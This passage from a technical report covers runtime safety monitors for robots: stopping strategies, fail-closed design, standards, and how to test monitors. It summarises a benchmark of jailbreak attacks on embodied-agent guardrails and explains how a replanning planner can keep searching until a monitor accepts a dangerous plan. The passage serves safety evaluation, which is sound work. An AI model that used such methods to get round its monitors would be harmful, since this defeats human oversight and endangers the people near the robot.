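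Each extra second of reaction time adds 2.6 metres. If a kitchen door is 2 metres from the arm, the robot has about half a second to react to someone walking in, even without allowances. KNOWS could meet that limit with its 49-millisecond cycle, but a 2-second query could not. The person alone covers 3.2 metres during the query, so slowing the robot doesn't solve the problem.

Gao and colleagues note that the useful response time depends on the physical process. Suppose a pan tilts by 20 degrees per second and the bread starts to slide at 25 degrees. An alarm at 15 degrees leaves half a second before that happens, enough for a 0.1-second check and 0.3 seconds of braking. If the robot is about to put a metal bowl in the microwave, a slow model can finish its check before the robot presses the start button.

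### Choosing a response

The best response depends on how close the danger is and what the robot is holding.

| Response | Suitable when | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Stop: brake as fast as possible | A person is close and the load cannot spill | The arm throws its load or traps a person against a counter |
| Hold: keep position and grip under power | The object would fall if the gripper opened | The hazard keeps approaching, or the pan keeps heating |
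| Cut the action back | The movement is slightly too fast or too close | No small change removes the hazard |
| Retreat | A person keeps approaching | Something behind the arm blocks the way |
| Replan | The robot has dropped or misplaced an object | The new plan takes too long or repeats the mistake |
| Ask a person | An important fact is missing, such as what a bottle contains | Nobody answers while the robot is holding a hot pan |

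A robot can use several of these in turn. Code-as-Monitor, for example, stops the arm before it replans.

A robot can also start responding before the danger is serious. *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026) describes robot cells with an outer warning field and an inner protective field. The robot slows steadily as a person crosses the warning field and stops when the person enters the protective one. If the fields begin at 2 metres and 1 metre, the robot runs at half speed when a person is 1.5 metres away. A false alarm in the outer field only delays the work, so graded slowing could also suit monitors that are too unreliable to trigger a full stop.

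When a person comes too close, Bricher and Müller's system doesn't stop the robot but slows it to a speed at which a collision should stay within the force and pressure limits for the nearest body part. In a screwing task, this shortened the work cycle by up to 15% compared with conventional safety equipment. The system doesn't have to leave room for the robot to come to a full stop, but a speed that is safe when the robot's hand is empty may not be safe when it is holding a knife.

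Frequent stopping can severely limit how much work a robot does. In *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions*, Parma, Tonola and colleagues (2026) simulated an arm doing pick-and-place work for 15,000 seconds near a person whose movements they had recorded. An arm that could only slow down or stop on its planned path completed 41 laps. With a barrier filter that also allowed detours, it completed 994, but it strayed far from the path, risking collisions with nearby equipment. A second version of the filter, which kept the arm within a narrow tube around the path, reduced the average deviation by 63%.

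### When stopping causes harm

Tsai and colleagues use thought experiments to show that stopping a robot to prevent an injury can cause one. In one, a person steps in front of a household robot that is delivering a drink. The robot's usual stop works with an empty container, but with a full one it throws the contents at the person. A gentler stop could avoid both the collision and the spill, but only if it begins earlier. In other cases, dropping an object hurts someone, or freezing mid-movement makes the robot lose its balance. Refusing to continue a task also doesn't remove the danger if the robot is already holding a hot drink, because it still has to put the drink down somewhere safe.

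Hynninen and Kyrki (2026), in *Model-Predictive Spill-Free Emergency Stopping for Liquid-Manipulating Robots*, measured this trade-off with a real arm carrying water in a cylinder 8 centimetres wide. In one test the arm was moving at about 0.5 metres per second. A stop that ignored the liquid took 0.72 seconds and tilted the water's surface by 26.4 degrees. Their controller, which predicts the sloshing, took 0.99 seconds and kept the tilt to 5.0 degrees. At the wall of the cylinder, the water rose by about 2 centimetres in the first case and 0.35 centimetres in the second:

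rise = radius × tan(tilt) = 4 cm × tan 26.4° ≈ 2.0 cm.

The gentler stop took 0.27 seconds longer than the ordinary one. A person walking at 1.6 metres per second covers 43 centimetres in that time, and the arm moves about 7 centimetres farther if it brakes evenly. The robot would therefore need about half a metre more separation when it carries a full cup. In a test from another point in the motion, the gentler stop still reduced the sloshing but took no longer, so the extra stopping time depends on how the arm is moving.

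The controller assumes that the liquid is level with the container, and its model suits simple shapes better than mugs. It also treats every direction as equally safe, so it might swing the cup towards the person while slowing it down.

Emergency stops are a problem for walking robots. In *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*, Ding, Cui and colleagues (2026) explain that machine safety usually relies on cutting the power to bring a machine to rest. A humanoid without power would fall over, possibly onto someone. Its safe state is standing still, which requires power and working balance software. The Siemens team built a work cell with certified safety equipment up to the point where the stop command leaves the controller, but they could not certify the robot's own response to that command.

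### Switching to a simpler controller

The Simplex design addresses when to take control away from a policy. It combines a capable but untrusted controller, a simpler controller that engineers trust, and a switch between them. In a kitchen robot, the VLA would be the untrusted controller, and the trusted one might only brake the arm and keep the gripper closed.

The switch has to act while the trusted controller can still keep the robot safe. Suppose the hand moves towards a fixed shelf at 1 metre per second. It needs 15 centimetres to stop, and the software decides every 0.1 seconds, during which the hand covers 10 centimetres.

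- At 30 centimetres from the shelf, one more step leaves 20 centimetres, which is enough to brake, so the VLA keeps control.
- At 20 centimetres, one more step would leave only 10, so the trusted controller takes over at once. The hand stops 5 centimetres from the shelf.

A switch that waited until it was too late to brake would detect the danger correctly but still let the hand hit the shelf. The hand needs a longer braking distance when it carries a full cup, so the switch has to act sooner. Tsai and colleagues ask whether a robot in an unfamiliar home would notice that its earlier estimate no longer applies.

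Simplex works best when a simple action makes the situation safe, as braking usually does for a table-mounted arm holding nothing. A robot holding a pot of boiling water eventually has to put it down, and finding a clear, stable surface requires much of the perception that the design was supposed to avoid. The switch also needs correct distances, so it fails just as a barrier filter does when the perception software misses a glass.

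### When the safeguard itself fails

If a monitor reports only violations, a crashed monitor looks the same as one that has found none. The policy's commands still reach the motors, but unchecked, which engineers call failing open. A safeguard that fails closed blocks motion unless it can confirm that the motion is allowed.

A common way to fail closed is a watchdog, a timer that stops the robot if a regular message doesn't arrive. Ding and colleagues use one for the wireless link to their humanoid. The timer's length adds to the worst-case delay. If the monitor crashes as a person approaches and the watchdog waits 0.3 seconds, the separation distance in the example rises from 0.89 to 1.67 metres. A shorter timer reduces the distance but stops the robot more often for brief network delays.

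A similar choice arises for barrier filters when no action satisfies their constraints. Agarwal's filter lets the policy's action through, while the tube version of Parma and colleagues' filter brakes as hard as the motors allow.

The way generated code checks a threshold can determine whether a monitor stops the robot when data is missing. Suppose the tracker loses the pan and returns "not a number" for its position. In Python, any greater-than or less-than comparison with that value is false. A program that requires `tilt < 15` for approval therefore stops the robot, but one that raises an alarm only if `tilt > 15` lets it continue. The two programs behave the same in nearly every ordinary test, so developers should also test them with missing data.

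Failing closed is safe only if the robot can stop safely. A humanoid still needs its balance software to carry out the watchdog's stop command, and that software may have crashed along with everything else on the robot's computer.

### What safety standards require

Safety engineers rate a protective function's performance level from a (lowest) to e (highest). The rating depends on how often dangerous hardware failures occur, how many of them the system detects, and how well it resists common-cause failures. The sensor maker SICK writes in *More safety for humans and machines* that the older ISO 10218 standard often required level d for every function, while the 2025 edition sets each function's level according to its risk.

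Ding and colleagues cite an emergency stop whose decision-making hardware has about 5 dangerous failures per billion hours. One standard calculation for redundant parts assumes that 10% of failures have a common cause (β = 0.1). These figures describe equipment breakdowns. A vision model can miss a child while every component works as designed, so a low hardware failure rate is no evidence that the monitor detects people reliably. There is also no reason to assume that two vision models share only 10% of their errors.

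The delay has to meet a similar standard of evidence. Bricher and Müller explain that the separation distance must be based on validated worst-case times, including the effects of hardware faults. They measured each of their vision methods for 300 seconds and describe the result as a feasibility study, not a certified safety system. A query to a language model over the internet would be much harder to validate, since its response time may have no firm upper limit.

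ISO 10218 does not cover home robots. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, 2026) describes it as limited to industrial settings. The standard's 2025 edition excludes consumer products and service robots that the public can approach. It counts laboratories as industrial workplaces but doesn't cover the hazards of handling acids, so meeting it would not show that a robot can safely pour hydrochloric acid. ISO 13482, the source of SafeGate's hazard templates, is closer to household use.

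The European Union's new Machinery Regulation, which applies from January 2027, requires an independent body to assess safety components whose behaviour evolves, fully or partly, through machine learning. How far this covers a model that stays fixed after training is open to interpretation. A monitor that learns from each day's work fits the description much more clearly than a fixed program that a language model wrote.

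A monitor like Code-as-Monitor would be very hard to certify as a safety function. GPT-4o writes a new program for each subgoal, so nobody can validate these programs before the robot is delivered. Their inputs also come from segmentation and tracking models whose error rates vary with the scene. More realistically, a language model could draft the rule during development, and engineers could then review it, set fixed limits and run it on certified hardware with certified sensors. They would then be certifying an ordinary program, and it would matter little that a model drafted it.

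Developers can still run an uncertified monitor alongside certified protection. Ding and colleagues use a laser scanner to stop their humanoid when it detects an obstacle, but they do not rely on this function in the safety case because they have not established its performance level or its independence. A generated monitor could likewise stop the robot when a pan tilts, as long as it cannot override the certified stop or restart the robot afterwards.

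## Testing whether a safeguard works

Before letting a generated monitor stop the arm whenever a pan tilts, a developer needs to know how often it misses a tilting pan and how often it stops a level one. A useful test follows this order:

1. List the hazards before reading the monitor's rules.
2. Run the policy with and without the safeguard.
3. Count the violations with a separate measurement.
4. Report misses, false alarms, task success and delay.
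5. Repeat the test in unfamiliar scenes.

### Hazards and runs

A tester who has read the monitor's rules tends to think of the cases those rules cover, such as tipping the pan when the rules limit tilt. A tester who starts by considering what could go wrong in the kitchen also thinks of a child beside the stove or a tea towel on the burner. A hazard that no rule covers should stay in the test and count as a miss, as the 16 scenarios outside *LabGuard*'s schema did.

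Existing safety documents are a good source of hazards to test for. *SafeManip* (Huang, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) draws on a workplace-safety manual and a food code from US agencies for its benchmark's eight categories. These include letting an object slip, touching a clean bowl after handling raw food, and putting a second plate into an occupied microwave.

Once a monitor has stopped a robot, nobody can tell whether something would have gone wrong. The tester should therefore first run the monitor in silent mode, where it records when it would have stopped the robot but doesn't intervene. Comparing these records with what happened shows the misses and false alarms. The tester should then repeat the runs from the same starting positions with the monitor able to stop the robot, to measure how much harm remains and how many tasks the robot still completes. Silent runs on a real robot need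 safe stand-ins, such as a dummy for a child or cold water for hot oil, because the monitor can't prevent an accident.

The tester should also include a trivial safeguard that refuses every task, as a comparison for both harm and completed tasks.

### Why a safeguard can't count its own misses

Suppose a robot breaks safety rules 100 times during a set of silent runs. Monitor A recognises 90 of these violations and monitor B recognises 40. If each monitor's own log is used to count violations, the robot appears to have broken fewer rules with B, the worse monitor, because a monitor records only the violations it recognises. A separate count of all 100 violations is needed to show that A missed 10 and B missed 60.

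*LabGuard*'s main simulator runs have this weakness, so the number of recorded violations could fall just because the safety layer recognised fewer of them.

In a simulator, a separate program can count violations from the true positions and forces. On a real robot, the tester can weigh the pan before and after the run, track it with motion-capture markers, or have people label video from a camera that neither the policy nor the monitor uses. These methods also produce errors. Wan and colleagues describe a testing tool with a published error rate for its violation check, which flagged 2 of 50 undisturbed runs. For video labeling, two people should label the same runs so that the tester can report how often they disagree.

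### SafeManip and LIBERO-Safety

SafeManip provides a separate count of violations in simulated tasks. Its software reads contacts, object motion and the gripper's state at every step, and checks them against ten temporal-logic rules using automata like those described earlier. A standard automaton would stay in its "violated" state after the robot dropped a cup, and so miss a second drop. SafeManip resets the automaton once the robot has recovered, so repeated violations can be counted.

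SafeManip then divides the number of violations by the number of events that could have led to one:

violation rate = violations / triggering events.

For the rule that a grasp must stay stable until release, every grasp is a triggering event. Suppose a robot without a safeguard makes 200 grasps, of which 20 become unstable. With a safeguard that stops many runs early, it makes 50 grasps, of which 5 become unstable. Violations have fallen by 75%, but 10% of grasps become unstable in both cases. The safeguard has made the robot do less without making its grasps any safer.

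*LIBERO-Safety* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measures whether a policy can finish a task without breaking a safety rule. The benchmark has 75 simulated tasks in five groups: grasping objects by a safe part, working with a person, avoiding obstacles on a table, avoiding a hand that holds an object, and refusing dangerous instructions. In the first four groups, any violation ends the run and counts as a failure. A separate collision rate distinguishes collisions from other failures. With unfamiliar hand-held objects, the VLA π0.5 succeeded in 51.3% of runs and collided in 10.0%, so most of its failures involved no collision.

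Ending a run at the first violation hides any later ones. SafeLIBERO instead lets the robot continue after a collision. *MANIGUARD* (2026) notes that safety tests built on LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated tabletop tasks, mainly check single moments. Such checks can detect a collision, but not a robot that touches raw chicken and then a clean bowl.

SafeManip and LIBERO-Safety were designed to compare policies. A developer can use them to test a safeguard by running the same policy with and without it.

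### A detection rate that came from the settings

Testers can also cause violations deliberately, so that they know when each one happens. In *Harnessing Embodied Agents*, Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) did this with an arm on a mobile base in the Gazebo simulator. They introduced six kinds of violation, including excessive force and a person coming too close. Their runtime monitor missed 38.7% of all violations and detected only 24.8% of those in which a person came too close.

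These figures don't measure how well any sensor works. For each violation, the simulation decided at random whether the monitor detected it, with a probability that depended on the robot's environment profile. Qin and colleagues set the four probabilities to 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 and used the profiles equally often, so the expected detection rate was

(0.3 + 0.5 + 0.7 + 0.9) / 4 = 0.60.

The measured rate was 61.3%. The paper attributes the difference to the monitor having several chances to detect a violation that continues.

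Qin and colleagues explain the low figure for people in a similar way. The monitor checks for people only in the profile for spaces that humans share with the robot. If a quarter of the trials use that profile and its detection probability is 0.9, the expected rate is 22.5%, close to the measured 24.8%. (The paper puts the profile's share at about a third, which doesn't fit four equally likely profiles.)

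Qin and colleagues defend the lower settings as a way to limit false alarms. But when they varied the detection probability from 0 to 1, they reported detection, unsafe continuation and recovery without a false-alarm rate for the monitor, so their results can't show which setting is best.

In the study's profile for restricted use of a real robot, the monitor ignores people, so it would raise no alarm if someone walked in. Testers should report results for each profile separately, because an average across profiles would hide this design risk.

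### How many violations a test needs

Suppose a monitor catches all 54 violations in a test. If its true miss rate is p and its errors are independent, the chance of this result is (1 − p)⁵⁴. The upper limit on p at 95% confidence is the value that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)⁵⁴ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/54) ≈ 0.054.

The monitor could therefore miss 5.4% of violations, or about one in 18, and still get a perfect score in one test out of 20. It would have to catch 299 violations in a row to show that its miss rate is below 1%, and about 3,000 to show that it is below 0.1%.

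All 54 trials must contain a violation, so if one run in five does, the tester needs about 270 runs. The violations must also vary, because 54 nearly identical recordings of one tipping pan provide little evidence about other pans.

False alarms become a bigger problem when unsafe runs are rarer than the one in 100 assumed earlier. Suppose one run in 1,000 is unsafe, and a monitor catches 95% of unsafe runs and raises a false alarm on 5% of safe ones. Over 100,000 runs, it catches 95 of the 100 unsafe runs and raises 4,995 false alarms on the other 99,900. The share of correct alarms is

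95 / (95 + 4,995) = 1.9%.

In a test with equal numbers of safe and unsafe runs, 95% of alarms from the same monitor would be correct. Published tests often contain many failures, so their share of correct alarms can be far higher than a user would experience. A robot that does 20 tasks a day would stop needlessly about once a day and have an unsafe run about once in 50 days. For half of its alarms on this robot to be correct, the monitor would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.1%.

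### Protection, usability and delay

A safeguard can improve on one measure while getting worse on the others. In *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested six guardrails that check instructions, plans or named actions. They used the same simulated household robot for all six, with GPT-4o as its planner. They gave it 300 safe tasks and 300 harmful ones, and altered the harmful instructions in several ways to try to get past the guardrails.

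The table shows four of the guardrails. AgentSpec and RoboSafe apply written or generated rules, while Llama Guard and EMBGuard are trained models that classify text as safe or unsafe. The last column gives each guardrail's own processing time.

| Guardrail | Intervened on harmful tasks | Harm occurred | Intervened on safe tasks | Time per safe task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 47.7% | – | – |
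| AgentSpec | 19.5% | 35.6% | 3.4% | Almost 0 s |
| Llama Guard, checking the instruction | 60.0% | 20.1% | 2.7% | Under 1 s |
| EMBGuard, checking the plan | 62.0% | 19.6% | 31.1% | Under 1 s |
| RoboSafe | 92.8% | 5.8% | 91.0% | 22.8 s |

RoboSafe prevented the most harm, but it blocked safe tasks almost as often as harmful ones. A guardrail that refused 91% of all tasks at random would have allowed harm in about 4.3% of the harmful ones (0.09 × 47.7%), slightly less than RoboSafe did. The robot completed 64.8% of the safe tasks without a guardrail and 11.3% with RoboSafe, a much larger drop than in *RoboSafe*'s own tests.

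Llama Guard had the best balance of the four, although harm still occurred in a fifth of the harmful tasks. Adding a camera image reduced the share of harmful instructions it intervened on from 60.0% to 45.5%. Wang, Wang and colleagues suggest that the ordinary household objects in the image may bias the model towards a "safe" verdict.

The number of interventions can also be misleading. RoboGuard did not intervene on 82% of the harmful tasks, but harm occurred in only 23.9%, half the rate without a guardrail. The paper attributes the reduction to RoboGuard's replanning, which is hard to reconcile with its definition of the 82% as runs where the guardrail never intervened.

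For some tasks, software decided whether harm had occurred by comparing the final state of the simulated objects with a stored goal. For the others, GPT-4o decided, although it had also planned the robot's actions. The guardrails ranked in the same order when DeepSeek-V3.2 was the planner, so any bias GPT-4o has towards its own plans probably doesn't explain the differences between the guardrails.

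Delay is also easy to mismeasure. Wang, Wang and colleagues report that tasks took 4.45 times as long with RoboSafe as without a guardrail, but this ratio includes blocked tasks, which end early. A guardrail that blocks many tasks can therefore seem faster than it is. For a moving robot, the tester should measure the longest time between the hazard appearing and the robot coming to a stop.

### Unfamiliar scenes

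After the first round, the tester should change the objects, layout, lighting, wording and people, ideally one at a time. The tester should keep the monitor's thresholds fixed, since adjusting them to the new scenes would hide the drop in performance that users will experience.

Task success may not reveal that a robot has become less safe. When Cui and colleagues rearranged the objects in their tabletop tasks, π0.5's success rate fell only from 58.0% to 56.3%, but its collision rate rose from 2.7% to 6.3%. The paper's procedure implies about 150 runs per condition, so collisions rose from 4 to 9 or 10, and part of that rise may be due to chance.

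### Injecting faults into shared inputs

Ordinary tests may contain too few camera faults to show what happens when the policy and the safeguard share a camera. A tester can send separate copies of the video to the policy and the safeguard, then add the same fault, such as a patch of glare over a glass, to the policy's copy alone, to the safeguard's copy alone, and finally to both. The table shows invented results for 200 runs per condition.

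| Copy with the fault | Policy moves into the glass's space | Safeguard misses it | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 5 | 0 | 0% |
| Policy's only | 100 | 4 | 4% |
| Safeguard's only | 5 | 3 | 60% |
| Both | 100 | 60 | 60% |

A fault in one copy of the camera image leads to three or four collisions in 200 runs, while a fault in both copies leads to 60. If the robot has only one camera, real glare always affects both. A test that disturbed only the policy's copy would therefore measure a miss rate of 4%, when the rate under real glare would be 60%.

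The third row contains only five dangerous movements, too few to estimate the miss rate reliably. The tester can add more by replaying recorded dangerous movements, which also makes it possible to test the safeguard on the same movements in every condition.

If the miss rate rises when only the policy's copy has the fault, the safeguard must depend on the policy in some other way. KNOWS, for example, would still take its target from the policy's attention, even if its own image were clean. The same method works for other shared parts. The tester could delete the glass from the object detector's output, or shift its position in the shared list by 5 centimetres, for one program at a time.

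No published study appears to have compared all of these conditions for a robot safeguard, but some experiments cover one of them. Agarwal shifted the hazard's position only in the filter's model, and Darwish and colleagues replaced only the object labels that OGAM uses. Yu and colleagues disturbed the images that both ActFovea and the policy received.

### Nine metrics for reporting

Wan and colleagues propose nine metrics for any method that scores robot behaviour.

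| Metric | What to report |
|---|---|
| Independent run count | The number of runs behind each rate, for every condition |
| Error rate by type | False positives and false negatives separately, with the number of labels for each |
| Run type | Whether a person, a script or the policy being judged produced the runs |
| Agreement with human labels | How often the method agrees with people, and how often two people agree |
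| Calibration | The difference between a score and the actual success rate of runs with that score |
| Transfer to another robot | The error on a new robot minus the error on the robots used for training |
| Gain that transfers | The share of a policy's improvement in training that other scoring methods confirm |
| Error over training | The error on runs from the first and last versions of a policy |
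| False positives under search | Bad runs that the method accepts, found by deliberately searching for them |

For a runtime safeguard, the rate of each type of error matters most. Wan and colleagues use "false positive" for a bad run that the method accepts, which this report calls a miss. The number of runs matters next, because without it nobody can calculate how high the true miss rate might be. The type of run also matters, because a detector's accuracy on one type may not carry over to another. In one study that Wan and colleagues review, the same detector's accuracy differed by eight percentage points between recorded video and video generated by a world model.

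The search metric matters whenever a robot can try again after a refusal, because a planner that keeps proposing new plans is in effect searching for one that the monitor accepts. Suppose the monitor misses 5% of dangerous plans and its errors are independent. If the planner proposes up to ten dangerous plans, the chance that the monitor accepts one is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. None of the agreement rates that Wan and colleagues collected came from runs produced by such a search.

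Two of the nine metrics, gain that transfers and error over training, matter mainly when developers train a policy against the safeguard's verdicts. None of the nine covers delay, which Wan and colleagues list as a requirement for runtime use, so testers should also measure the worst-case delay.

### A checklist for claimed results

Suppose a paper claims that its safeguard caught 95% of violations. Readers should check the following points:

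- Did the safeguard get the objects' positions from cameras or from the simulator? With simulator state, the 95% leaves out every miss caused by a perception error.
- Did the test measure harm or task failure? Catching 95% of failed tasks is little evidence that a detector catches harm.
- Who counted the violations? If the safeguard did, or another program with the same rules, some of its misses are absent from the total.
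- How many violations did the test contain? If the safeguard caught 19 of 20, its true catch rate could be as low as 78% at 95% confidence.
- What was the baseline? The comparison should include the same policy without a safeguard, unlike the one in *LabGuard*'s abstract.
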